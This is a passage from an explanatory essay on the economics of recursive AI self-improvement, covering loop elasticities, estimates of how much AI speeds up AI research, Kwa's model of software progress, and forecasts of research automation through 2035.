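The most direct recent estimate is that the loop in which AI improves AI is too weak for growth to become vertical. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents this loop as a chain of effects. Each effect has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent, and the strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities. For example, if a loop has two elasticities of 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.4, so a 10 percent improvement in AI leads to a further 4 percent, then 1.6 percent, and the total stops near 17 percent. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

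By their rough calculation, the loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI could become very good at improving its scores on AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. Those scores could then rise sharply with little effect on the economy.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors call their numerical estimates very loose and a first draft. Their most uncertain estimate is of how much improvements in AI would speed up algorithmic progress. Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could stop an acceleration early, but the two co-authors don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

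Estimates of how much AI currently speeds up work also vary widely. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study in which developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a speedup of 1.7 times for all AI research labour, and Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of 4 times for coding.

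Faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor if they still have to wait for experiments. In Kwa's equation, multiplying labour by m multiplies the speed of software progress by m^α. The table uses his range for α and assumes, generously, that the speedup applies to all research labour.

| Speedup of research labour | Speedup of software progress |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 to 7% |
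| 1.7 times | 5 to 20% |
| 2 times | 7 to 27% |
| 4 times | 14 to 62% |

With an α of 0.2, doubling the pace of progress would take a 32-fold increase in research labour, so even the staff survey's figure would not be enough. The survey can therefore be accurate even though Anthropic denies that AI had doubled its pace of progress by the time of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic claims that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research in August 2026. In the same model, if AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 1.35 for 26 percent. The real figure could be higher because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower because people supervise the work it does lead. Both the 26 percent share and OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern are the companies' own assessments. If they are roughly right,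 AI is already speeding up AI research, but by much less than a self-sustaining loop would need.

The share of work AI does, f, could rise quickly. Labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which grows very fast as f approaches 1 and reaches 100 at 99 percent automation. Even then, with Kwa's exponents and an unchanged supply of chips, software would improve only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast.

AI could do better than this by choosing better experiments, a skill known as research taste. Kwa doesn't model research taste separately, but says that superhuman taste could make a takeoff faster than he predicts. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The most valuable research decisions may be harder to check, so this is early evidence at best.

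Progress could still be enormous without such gains. Kwa assumes that computing power keeps growing, that people always do some of the research, and that time horizons don't grow super-exponentially. His median date for 99 percent automation is late 2032, although he doesn't put much weight on the exact year. By 2035, most of his simulations have AI companies producing 300 to 3,000 times as much research as today and software at least a thousand times as efficient. Software efficiency in these simulations grows more slowly than exponentially.
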